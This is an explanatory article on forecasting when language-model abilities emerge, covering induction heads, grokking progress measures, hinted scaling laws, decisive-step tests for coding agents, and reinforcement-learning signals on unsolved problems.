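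GSM8K is harder to interpret. The fine-tuning data contained about 600,000 maths examples, enough to teach a model a good deal of mathematics as well as how to present an answer. GSM8K also has no simple equivalent of the cloze version, because the model has to work out the answer. That the 19-point gap disappeared shows that older models could catch up with practice, but not that they could already do the maths.

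Snell and colleagues tried several ways of moving the MMLU threshold. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of none did not meaningfully move it. They also tried prefix tuning, which trains a short string of artificial tokens to put before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. This improved models that were already past the threshold but did not meaningfully move the threshold itself. But rank-1 LoRA, a very restricted form of fine-tuning, moved it about as far as full fine-tuning did.

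These results are mixed evidence on whether the model already had the ability. If it did and needed only the right instructions, a better prompt should have brought the ability out. But rank-1 LoRA can make only a simple kind of change to each part of the network, which suggests that most of what the model needed was already in place. Still, the method adjusts hundreds of thousands of numbers in a model with 3 billion parameters, so it could teach the model something. Snell and colleagues also note that hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt might have moved the threshold further.

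Even after fine-tuning, models scored near the floor on MMLU and GSM8K until their pretraining loss was low enough. If fine-tuning installed the whole ability, the amount of pretraining should hardly matter, so the task data must have built on something from pretraining. On CoLA, however, fine-tuning on the full dataset lowered the threshold enough that even the weakest model in the experiment passed it.

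Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning speeds up a change already under way inside the model or brings out an ability the model already has. Test scores would rise in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the model's internal mechanisms before and after fine-tuning to tell the two apart.

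## Induction heads: internal signs before behaviour changes

Researchers can tell that an ability is forming before it affects test scores only if they know which mechanism inside the model produces it. They know this for very few abilities. One of the best understood is the ability to continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, which depends on components called induction heads.

### How an induction head works

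Most language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers, each containing attention heads. For every token, an attention head calculates how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies information mainly from the tokens with the most weight.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that appears twice. During the second copy, the head attends to the token that followed the current one in the first copy and makes the model more likely to output it.

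Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, with each word being one token. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds to each word a record of the word before it, so the record for "Dursley" is "Mrs". In a later layer, the induction head finds the word whose record matches the current word, here "Dursley", and raises the probability that it comes next. This works even for pairs of words that never occurred together in training. The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head relies on the previous-token head's output, so ordinary one-layer models never develop it.

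Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from context by comparing its loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. In models with more than one layer, the difference grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then levelled off. Induction heads formed in the same period, but the overall loss showed only a small bump. Some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "The Dursleys" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then.

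In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. When Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a single layer could do the work of both heads, one-layer models gained the ability. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt later attributed learning from worked examples to different components, called function vector heads.

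Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings largely determine when induction heads form. If B is the number of text passages in each training step and C is the number of tokens in each passage, the heads form after about

N = e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

training tokens. Doubling B delays them by about 55% in tokens, and doubling C by about 30%. The number of parameters made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion. With passages of 16 tokens or fewer, however, the heads did not form at all within a billion tokens, apparently because such short passages contain too little repetition. A model that fails for this reason probably needs longer passages, not more parameters.

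### Hidden progress

A long period of failure followed by sudden success could mean that training searches at random until it happens to find a solution. Barak, Edelman and colleagues tested this on the parity problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). A random search is more likely to succeed on its first step than on any later one, but none of their million runs succeeded near the start. They concluded that the networks were making steady progress that error and loss did not show.

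Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed this progress in detail on modular addition in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The model soon memorised the training answers, but its test accuracy stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) had given this delayed generalisation its name.

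Nanda and colleagues took the finished model apart and found that it treats numbers as angles. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine equals 1 when c is correct. A single value of k is not enough. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. If all five cosines count equally, that wrong answer scores only about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right one.

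This let Nanda and colleagues track the mechanism as it formed. They removed the five frequencies from the model's output and measured its loss on the training problems, which they called the excluded loss. The removal hardly affects this loss if the model has only memorised the answers, but raises it if the model uses those frequencies to calculate the answers.

| Epochs | Excluded loss | Test loss | Change inside the model |
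|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Falls | High | It memorises the training answers |
| 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Still high | The addition mechanism forms |
| 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

At epoch 9,000, the model would still have got most new problems wrong if tested, because memorised components were interfering with its output, although its addition mechanism was almost complete. The memorised components later disappeared because the training procedure penalised large parameters, and the addition mechanism could solve the problems with smaller ones. Nanda and colleagues observed one mechanism replacing another, which Hu and colleagues only suggested as a cause of accelerated emergence in language models.

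The excluded loss is seriously limited as a warning because Nanda and colleagues could define it only after studying the finished model, and they had no way to predict when test accuracy would rise. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), nearly all evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is retrospective in this way. The review describes similar sequences in language models, such as mechanisms for recalling facts that form while factual accuracy is still flat. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining* (2025) tries to monitor generalisation in larger models by tracking changes in their internal pathways after the loss has levelled off.

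### A 50% score without the mechanism

In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads form so suddenly. They showed small transformers two labelled images, then a third image from the same class as one of them, and asked for its label. There were five possible labels, so random guessing would score 20%.

Accuracy first settled at about 50%, then jumped to 99.99%. At 50%, the models had learned to choose one of the two labels they were given but not to match the images. This shortcut raised the score well above chance, but it was not a half-reliable version of the final method.

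To explain the jump, Singh and colleagues fixed parts of the mechanism in their finished form from the start of training and let the model learn the rest. They identified three parts: attending to the previous token and copying it forward, finding the match, and copying the answer to the output. When the model had to learn only one part, its loss fell smoothly. The parts do little separately, so performance jumps only when all three are fairly well developed. More image classes delayed the matching part, while more labels delayed the copying part. A researcher who knows which part is limiting a model could therefore choose better training data than one who sees only the 50%.

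### Forecasting when the ability will appear

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to use the previous-token head as an advance warning. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers, differing only in their random seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. The ability counted as present once a model's advantage in predicting repeated sequences reached 2 nats, which means giving the right token about seven times as much probability.

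The 30 models reached this level after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. The order in which their previous-token heads formed almost exactly matched the order in which they gained the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 would be a perfect match). The median warning was 975 steps, about 15% of the way through training. Howe also tested a rule based on training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight. It ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened.

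The models also became slightly better at copying before the sudden rise. This early improvement had a correlation of −0.03 with the time at which the ability appeared, so it was not useful for predicting which model would acquire the ability first. With 30 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about −0.4 and 0.35, so a weak relationship is plausible but one close to 0.977 is not. The result is evidence against using partial success to predict when an ability will appear. Because all 30 models acquired the ability, the result does not show whether partial success helps predict if an ability will appear at all.

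A warning is useful only if it does not go off when the ability is not coming. Howe therefore trained models that could not acquire the ability. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None of them triggered an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the first ten anyway, but the language was so simple that the head was useful only when passages repeated.

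Howe then designed a language in which the next token depended partly on the previous one, making a previous-token head useful even without repetition. In ten models that could not learn induction, the head formed anyway, so an alarm based on the head alone was wrong all ten times. Howe therefore combined two signals, requiring both the head and some early improvement in copying at the same test. The combined alarm was never triggered in the ten blocked models. In ten others that did learn induction, it perfectly ranked the times at which they learned it, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Partial success was therefore useful, but only when combined with evidence about the mechanism.

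Across all the experiments, the appropriate signal gave no false alarms in 33 blocked models. If the models count as independent draws from the cases that matter, this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 8.7%, by the formula for zero successes.

Howe also fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on new models. The forecast was that the ability would appear 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and this was right for all ten models in one new setting and nine of ten in another. But halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, more than doubled the delay. Howe then replaced the fixed delay with a ratio, forecasting that the ability would appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time. This was right for all five models at another learning rate. The ratio is more general but less precise. After an alarm at step 5,500, the ability would be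 expected between about steps 6,100 and 7,500, a range nearly as wide as the spread among the original 30 models.

### From small models to public ones

Howe found the same order of events in public language models. After 1 billion training tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token score of 0.22, more than twice the alarm threshold, but its copying advantage was −0.14 nats, so it had the precursor without the ability. The ability had appeared by the next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens.

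OLMo-2's behaviour at 1 billion tokens gave no reason to expect this, but the previous-token head alone would not have justified a confident forecast either. The head could have formed for other reasons, because in ordinary text, as in Howe's second language, the previous word often helps to predict the next one. The long gap between checkpoints also makes it impossible to say how far in advance the head formed. An ability can also weaken after it has formed, as when the 70-million-parameter Pythia model lost much of its induction score later in training.

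These results come from a single author, who ran the experiments on one consumer graphics card. The forecasts cover only tiny models, artificial languages and one ability whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. Howe acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor, and that developers of the largest models usually have only one training run and no blocked models for comparison. A more general internal signal, which required no knowledge of the task, looked promising in Howe's grokking experiments but failed on new runs.

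### When the random seed decides the outcome

In Howe's 30 models, the random seed made a difference of at most about 30% to when the ability appeared. On some other tasks, the seed determines whether a model acquires the ability at all, as in the addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues.

If a run succeeds with probability q, and successful and failed runs have average scores s and f, the average over many runs is

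average score = q · s + (1 − q) · f

As models grow, q can rise gradually while any single series of models jumps from f to s. Suppose the chance of success is 10%, 50% and 90% at three successive sizes. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 40.5% chance of seeing the jump at the second size and the same chance at the third, so two developers using the same recipe could easily report different thresholds.

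A single failed model is therefore weak evidence about whether other models of the same size would fail. After one failed training run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another run would succeed is 95%. Sampling the failed model 100,000 times would estimate its success rate very well but would not lower this bound, because all the samples come from the same training run.

Scale can also determine whether a model can succeed at all. In the addition experiments, no one-layer model, however wide, handled problems longer than those in its training data. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, but most succeeded only at larger sizes.

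Zhao and colleagues found that runs could also split into successes and failures on MMLU. To avoid the cost of training many language models from scratch, they replaced the last attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random values and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of data. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, some scored near zero because they did not give valid multiple-choice answers, while others scored at least 25%, the level of chance. All 80 runs scored around chance or better above 20%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter models did so at 10%. A larger share of MMLU questions and more parameters both made success more likely, but much of what the models relearned was how to answer in the right format.

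An experiment on English grammar shows that partial success in smaller models can also come before complete failure in larger ones. Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. Most three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences that distinguished the rules, so they were applying neither consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

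In ordinary pretraining, the seed often matters less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, apart from two clear outliers among the 50 runs, both of which had sudden spikes in loss during training. However, models with similar averages often disagreed on individual questions, with agreement only about halfway between chance and perfect. Every model scored at chance on the harder tests, so the comparison cannot show whether some runs would succeed and others fail on those tasks at the smallest size where success is possible.

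## Maths and coding tests with part of the solution supplied

Researchers can give a model part of the solution and see whether it can finish the rest, even when they don't know the mechanism behind the ability. Two studies from late 2026 did this with models that scored at or near zero. One predicted how well larger models would do, and the other how well base models would do after post-training.

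### Three kinds of hint

In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Suze van Adrichem, Luke Bailey, Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues at Stanford University turned each test into a series of easier versions. The hint level, H, sets how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. H serves much the same purpose as the amount of task data in the fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues, but changing H does not change the model.

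The tests used three kinds of hint, including truncation and masking. With truncation, the prompt includes the first part of a worked solution (the first 30% at a hint level of H = 0.3), and the model has to work out the rest. With masking at the same level, the prompt includes 30% of the words, chosen at random from the whole solution.

The third kind, logit mixing, has the model write its answer jointly with a stronger model, the teacher. Before a model picks each token, it gives every possible token a score called a logit. Logit mixing adds the two models' scores,

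combined logit = model's logit + H × teacher's logit

and picks the next token using the total. H can go above 1 here. As it rises, the teacher takes over, until every model scores the same as the teacher.

The tests were GSM8K, AIME (a US maths competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999) and 176 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of very hard expert questions. GSM8K comes with worked solutions. For the other two, stronger models wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer.

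A hint that includes the answer would only test copying, so another model rewrote the AIME and HLE solutions to stop just before the answer. The team then checked the rewritten solutions and found that 4 of the 600 for AIME and 2 of the 1,760 for HLE still revealed the answer.

Some kinds of help are useless for forecasting. Suppose that a tester hands over the right answer on a random 30% of questions. Every model that scores zero without help will now score 30%, however close it was to solving the problems. In general, accuracy with this kind of help is

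H + (1 − H) × accuracy without help

so the new score contains no information that was not in the old one. Van Adrichem and colleagues proved that hints of this type can't improve the best possible forecast. A useful hint has to leave the model some work to do, so that stronger models make better use of it than weaker ones.

### Trading help against scale

Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even in models that scored near zero without hints. Larger models also generally stayed ahead of smaller ones at every level. The team described both trends with one formula:

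accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that Ruan and colleagues used, and C is the base-10 logarithm of the model's training computation or number of parameters. L and A are the lower and upper ends of the curve. Accuracy stays at the floor, F, until the curve rises above it.

Above the floor, accuracy depends only on β₁C + β₂H, so extra help can make up for a smaller model. If training computation falls by a factor of ten, raising H by β₁/β₂ brings accuracy back to where it was. The table shows this with invented constants (β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8, β₃ = −47, L = 0, A = 1 and F = 2%):

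| Training computation (FLOPs) | H = 0 | H = 0.25 | H = 0.5 | H = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 2% | 2% | 5% | 27% |
| 10^21 | 2% | 5% | 27% | 73% |
| 10^22 | 5% | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 73% | 95% | 99% |

The 27% entries lie on a diagonal because each extra 0.25 of help has the same effect as multiplying computation by ten. Someone who tested only the two smallest models without hints would see 2% twice and have no trend to extend. With hints, the same two models' scores show how much accuracy depends on help (across each row) and on scale (down each column), which is enough to predict the 27% in the bottom left corner.

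The prediction works only if help substitutes for scale at the same rate everywhere. When the team plotted lines of equal accuracy from real results, most were roughly parallel diagonals, as the formula requires. The largest departures were near the floor, where the lines for masking flattened out across the smaller models. This is a weakness because developers would most want to use the method on models near the floor.

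### Forecasting the Delphi ladder

A fair test of such a forecast needs a model ladder, a series of models that share one training recipe and differ only in scale. The team used Delphi, a ladder from the open-model project Marin. Delphi's models range from 447 million to 25 billion parameters and from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs.

Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the documentation for one of the project's models, reports that the project predicted the largest model's final loss to within 0.2% using 300 times less computation than training that model took. Test scores were much less informative because they stay near chance below about 10^21 FLOPs, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly.

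The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. Using logit mixing on models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this score to within 3 percentage points. An ordinary sigmoid fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low, and adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points. Fitted to just the three smallest models, the ordinary sigmoid gave a prediction that was too high.

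The successful forecast covered a thousandfold increase in computation, like OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4. OpenAI had to leave out problems that its small models never solved, but hints let the Stanford team use models whose overall test scores were close to the minimum.

The result depended on having a suitable teacher. The team used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which splits text into the same tokens as Delphi, and put the full solution in its prompt. Truncation gave the weaker models much less help. Below 10^22 FLOPs, they scored at most 12% even when shown the entire solution except the answer. For increases in computation of more than tenfold, forecasts were much too low from masking alone and much too high from truncation alone. Averaging the two worked well only because the errors had opposite signs, which may not happen on another test.

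The number of times the team trained each model also mattered. The original ladder had a single run at most sizes, so the team trained more, with different random seeds, and averaged their scores. When they repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine different sets of small models, the average error was 3.3 points, compared with 10.2 points using only the original run at each size. Random differences between runs can therefore spoil a forecast even when the method is sound. The 25.9% score also comes from a single run, and another run of the same recipe might have scored a few points higher or lower.

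### Forecasting without hints

Marin forecasts test scores in two steps. It predicts a large model's loss on the written solutions, then converts that loss into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried this method on GSM8K as a comparison. When they fitted the curve to the small Delphi models alone, it predicted a score of almost zero at every size and missed the largest model's score by 16 to 24 points. The second step had the same problem as forecasting directly from the small models' scores, because all the scores used to fit the curve were near zero.

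Adding 11 stronger models from elsewhere produced a good curve, but forecasts from small models were still poor. The largest Delphi model was near the steepest part of the curve, where a tiny error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted score. A company training the strongest model yet also couldn't use this method, because it would have no stronger models to add.

On easier tests, hints may be unnecessary. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law accurately described how the logarithm of accuracy changed with training computation on several popular tests, provided the number of training tokens per parameter stayed fixed. This is a counterexample to the view that test scores are inherently unpredictable. But according to van Adrichem and colleagues,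 the method starts from models that already score above chance, so it does not help when models fail completely.

### When two scores near zero predict 100%

Most developers release a few finished models instead of a full series of increasing scale. The team therefore also tested families of post-trained models, using masking and truncation and measuring scale by the number of parameters. Across all families and tests, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 points with the ordinary sigmoid. In the main comparison, which repeated the forecasts with different numbers of small models, forecasts with hints were more accurate for the largest model in 17 of 19 cases.

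The ordinary method did worst on AIME with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. It predicted from the two smallest models that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but the true score was about 12%, an error of 88.2 points. The forecast with hints was off by 3.0 points.

A large part of this failure was probably bad luck in sampling. Each model tried all 60 AIME problems ten times, for 600 attempts in total. In a later experiment with 4,096 attempts per problem, the same two small models had success rates of 0.18% and 0.67%. At those rates, 600 attempts would produce about one success from the smaller model and four from the larger. The smaller model therefore had about a one in three chance of getting none. A sigmoid that starts from zero can be almost arbitrarily steep.

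Fitting a sigmoid to the two more precise rates gives a forecast of about 20% for the largest model, which is still too high but much closer than 100%. Much heavier sampling, as in PassUntil, could therefore have removed most of the error, but it would have taken about 400 times as many attempts. Hints can produce enough successes to measure with fewer attempts.

The team also tried treating extra attempts as a kind of hint, counting each doubling of k in pass@k as one more unit of help. This usually beat the ordinary sigmoid, but it did worse than masking and truncation combined.

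Logit mixing also had a problem on Qwen2.5. With moderate help, the smaller models scored higher than the larger ones. Larger models tend to be more confident, so the teacher had less influence over them at the same hint level. At H = 1, when the two models preferred different tokens, the teacher's choice ranked first 51% of the time for the 500-million-parameter model and 37% for the 7-billion-parameter one. A tester who didn't check for this difference could easily conclude that the ability shrinks with scale. Rescaling the teacher's logits mostly fixed the problem and cut the forecast error from 6.4 points to 4.8, but the team chose that correction after seeing the problem.

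### Could hints predict a success that never comes?

A forecasting method also has to recognise when a larger model will keep failing, which the main comparison does not test well. Van Adrichem and colleagues left out families in which every model scored zero, because they considered the prediction trivial, and families in which every model scored above zero. The remaining cases were those in which some models had failed and a larger one had succeeded, where hints can add the most.

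A developer with only small models cannot make that selection, as the unaided scores of two Qwen families on the HLE questions show:

| Parameters | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 billion | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 1.5–1.7 billion | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| 3–4 billion | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 7–8 billion | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| 14 billion | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| 32 billion | 2.4% | 10.6% |

Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models perform almost identically up to 8 billion parameters. Beyond that size, Qwen3 rises to 10.6% while Qwen2.5 stays at the same level. A good method would predict both results.

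The main comparison includes Qwen3 on this test but omits Qwen2.5. It also omits Google's Gemma-3, whose scores likewise stayed between 2.0% and 3.6% at every size. The team plotted the forecasts and the size of their errors for both omitted families in an appendix, but did not report how often a forecast wrongly predicted success. Without that count, the 4.3-point median is good evidence that hints help predict how high a score will rise, but much weaker evidence that they help predict whether it will rise at all.

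The method also requires a correct worked solution to every problem. The team dropped HLE questions for which it could not generate a solution, so its results don't cover problems that no current model can solve. A developer could still use the method on such problems if people had written solutions to them.

### Ranking models that almost always fail

Hints can also help to compare weak models. The team picked seven models that scored between 0.06% and 0.81% on AIME, and seven that scored between 1.7% and 3.0% on HLE. They established the correct ranking with thousands of attempts per problem on AIME and 1,024 on HLE, then checked how well much smaller samples reproduced it.

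One attempt per problem with a truncation hint ranked the models about as well as five unaided attempts on AIME and six on HLE. On AIME, however, a masking hint ranked them no better than an unaided attempt, because some model families benefited from it more than others and overtook models that were better without help.

On HLE, the correct order of the models depended on whether the measure was average accuracy or pass@k. At k = 5, the agreement between the two rankings was equivalent to putting 17 of the 21 pairs of models in the same order. At k = 50, it was equivalent to 11 of 21, about what chance would produce. On AIME, the two rankings were identical up to k = 50.

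Such disagreements can arise because the two measures reward different patterns of success. Suppose one model always solves the same 3 problems out of 100 and never solves the others, while a second solves each of 50 problems on 2% of attempts and never solves the rest. The first has the higher average accuracy, 3% against 1%. At pass@50, the first still scores 3%, but the second scores 32%. A developer who wants a reliable model might choose the first, while one who wants a promising model to train further might choose the second.

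### Coding agents and the decisive step

Hints may be more valuable for agents, which use tools such as a command line to carry out long tasks. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that a single attempt at one of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, which makes it too expensive to repeat thousands of times. They suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish.

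In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) used replays of this kind at NVIDIA to help developers decide which base model is worth an expensive round of post-training as a coding agent. When the team compared six base models on the full tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have checked, five solved nothing.

The team instead started from successful attempts by strong agents. They replayed each attempt and ran the task's tests on the code as it stood after different steps. The decisive step is the first one after which the code passes:

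T* = the smallest T for which the code after step T passes the tests

To save time, they searched by bisection, testing near the middle of the remaining steps and discarding half of them each time. This assumes that once the code passes, it keeps passing. If an agent fixed a bug, broke the code again and then repaired it, the search could return the later fix.

At the decisive step, the investigation is finished and one more action can solve the task. The team gave each base model the record of everything the agent had done up to this step, then tested the model in three ways.

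The first test measures the probability a model assigns to the agent's successful action. The team left out standard formatting, added up the negative base-2 logarithms of the action's token probabilities, and divided the total by the action's length in bytes. A lower score means a higher probability. On one set of attempts, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano scored 0.149 bits per byte and Qwen-3.5-35B scored 0.092. For a 200-byte edit, these scores mean probabilities of about one in 900 million and one in 350,000. Ordinary sampling would almost never produce that exact edit from either model, so it could not reveal the difference between them.

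In the second test, the model chooses between the successful action and three actions by other AI models that failed the same tests. The team asked each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, to cancel out any preference for a particular letter. The model could reason for up to 1,000 tokens before answering.

The third test is pass@k from the decisive step. The model takes over, has up to three actions to finish the task, and gets credit for any solution that passes. Of the three tests, this one is closest to the real task and requires the most compute.

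### How well the tests ranked ten models

Yu and colleagues applied the tests to ten public base models and compared the results with the scores of the models' post-trained versions on SWE-bench Verified. They took the successful attempts from SWE-bench Verified and two other sets of coding tasks, DeepSWE and SWE-Pro. The table gives the rank correlations for DeepSWE and SWE-bench Verified.

| Test at the decisive step | Attempts from DeepSWE | Attempts from SWE-bench Verified |
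|---|---|---|
| Probability of the successful action | 0.964 | 0.915 |
| Choice between four actions | 0.867 | 0.903 |
| pass@16 | 0.952 | 0.988 |

The paper's summary quotes the higher figure from each row, but the lower figures are also impressive. A correlation of 0.988 means that the test put only one neighbouring pair of models in the wrong order, and those two, Nemotron Ultra and Kimi K2, finished less than one percentage point apart. With attempts from SWE-Pro, the probability measure did about as well (0.96), but the correlation was only 0.61 for the choice between four actions and 0.83 for pass@32.

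Taking the probability measure only at the decisive step of the DeepSWE attempts gave a correlation of 0.964, compared with 0.915 when it was averaged over every step. More attempts did not always raise the correlation. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation for the third test fell from 0.988 at pass@16 to 0.906 at pass@32, because the best models were approaching the top of the scale and two of them tied.

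Most ordinary coding tests were much worse predictors, although base models can attempt them without any help. HumanEval, the set of short Python problems in OpenAI's GPT-4 forecast, had a correlation of −0.394, so models that did better on it tended to become slightly worse agents. MBPP, a similar test, had a correlation of 0.091. High scores on short, self-contained problems therefore did not predict which of these models would become good agents. The best of the ordinary coding tests, with a correlation of 0.830, was RepoBench XFirst, which requires completing code using other files from the same project.

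### Why the base models scored zero

The next table compares the six base models' scores on the full task, their pass@16 from the decisive step, and the scores of their post-trained versions. All the tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, but the middle column covers fewer of them.

| Base model | Full task | pass@16 from the decisive step | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 78% | 81% |
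| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 72% | 79% |
| Nemotron Ultra | 0% | 68% | 71% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B | 20% | 57% | 69% |
| Nemotron Super | 0% | 50% | 61% |
| Nemotron Nano | 0% | 27% | 39% |

Qwen-3.5-35B scored highest on the full task, although three of the models that scored zero became better agents. Yu and colleagues think Qwen was probably more familiar with the format of agent conversations, not better at coding.

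The other five mostly failed because they could not operate the tools. An agent has to write each action in an exact format, but base models often write something else. When the prompt stopped just before an action, 48% of one model's outputs continued as ordinary prose. More than half of those included a made-up tool reply or user message.

When the team wrote the first few characters of the action for the model, the share of outputs that contained a usable action rose from 27% to 50%, and the share that edited the code rose from 10% to 27%. Those characters contain no information about the bug, so they could only have helped with the format. This is better evidence of a tool-use problem than the scores from the decisive step, where the model also has the results of another agent's investigation. Success there doesn't prove that the model could have found the bug itself.

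Some failures had even less to do with the model. With a limit of 512 tokens per action, 95% of outputs were cut off mid-command. In another case, a model scored zero because the server running it was overloaded and the software recorded the missing replies as failed attempts. It scored 34.7% when the team reran the test.

### What ten models can establish

The sample is only ten models, and the team gives no confidence intervals. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval is roughly 0.63 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.903, and 0.42 to 0.96 for RepoBench's 0.830. These intervals overlap too much to tell which test is better. HumanEval's interval runs from about −0.82 to 0.31, so its correlation could easily be zero or slightly positive.

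High correlations were also fairly easy to get with these models, whose final scores ranged from 39% to 81%. Yu and colleagues judged 43% of the 1,682 software questions in APTBench, an earlier test for base models, to be invalid, for example because two options were identical and only one counted as correct. The average software score on APTBench still correlated at 0.879 with the final scores. A test with many faulty questions can apparently still rank models that differ this much in strength, because it measures general ability.

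The correlations were lower for command-line tasks, which are a different kind of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests these tasks, the tests built from DeepSWE had correlations of 0.833 for the probability of the successful action, 0.796 for the choice between four actions and 0.930 for pass@32. All ten models became at least moderately capable agents on SWE-bench Verified, so the study shows how to rank promising base models, but not how to spot one that post-training would fail to turn into an agent.

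Different companies had post-trained the ten models in different ways, which could have affected the ranking. To check this, the team gave three of the base models the same further training. They then scored 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified, the same order as their public versions. All three tests predicted that order when the team built them from attempts at SWE-Pro. With attempts from DeepSWE, two of the three tests got one pair the wrong way round. A random guess would put three models in the right order one time in six.

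## Reinforcement learning on problems a model never solves

Post-training turned base models that scored zero as coding agents into capable agents. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training makes its successful attempts more likely. This can improve a success rate of 1%, but if the model never succeeds, there are no successful attempts to reinforce. Reinforcement learning therefore directly tests whether occasional success can grow into a reliable ability and whether complete failure is permanent.

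### Why a group of failures gives no signal

For maths and coding problems, a program can check each answer, so the reward is usually 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. In a common method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

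An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for the group of attempts at the same problem. Many versions of the method then divide this by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so before any division the success has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has −0.125. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

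With a success rate of p, a group of n attempts therefore gives a signal with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n − p^n

| Success rate | Groups of 8 with a signal | Groups of 64 with a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 96% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |

With groups of eight attempts, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time gives a signal about once in three visits, and one that it solves 0.1% of the time gives a signal about once in 125. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons, describes a run in which the reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt.

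Problems that a model never solves are common. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems in DAPO-MATH-17K, a maths training set, within 32 attempts at each.

### Problems that only look unsolvable

Researchers identify unsolvable problems by sampling a model's answers, so some of the problems they label unsolvable have a low success rate rather than a zero one. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) follows 3,795 problems on which a model failed its first eight attempts. Cumulative pass@8 on these problems rose to about 65% during training, even though training used no answer key. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so the model could probably solve many of these problems some of the time before training.

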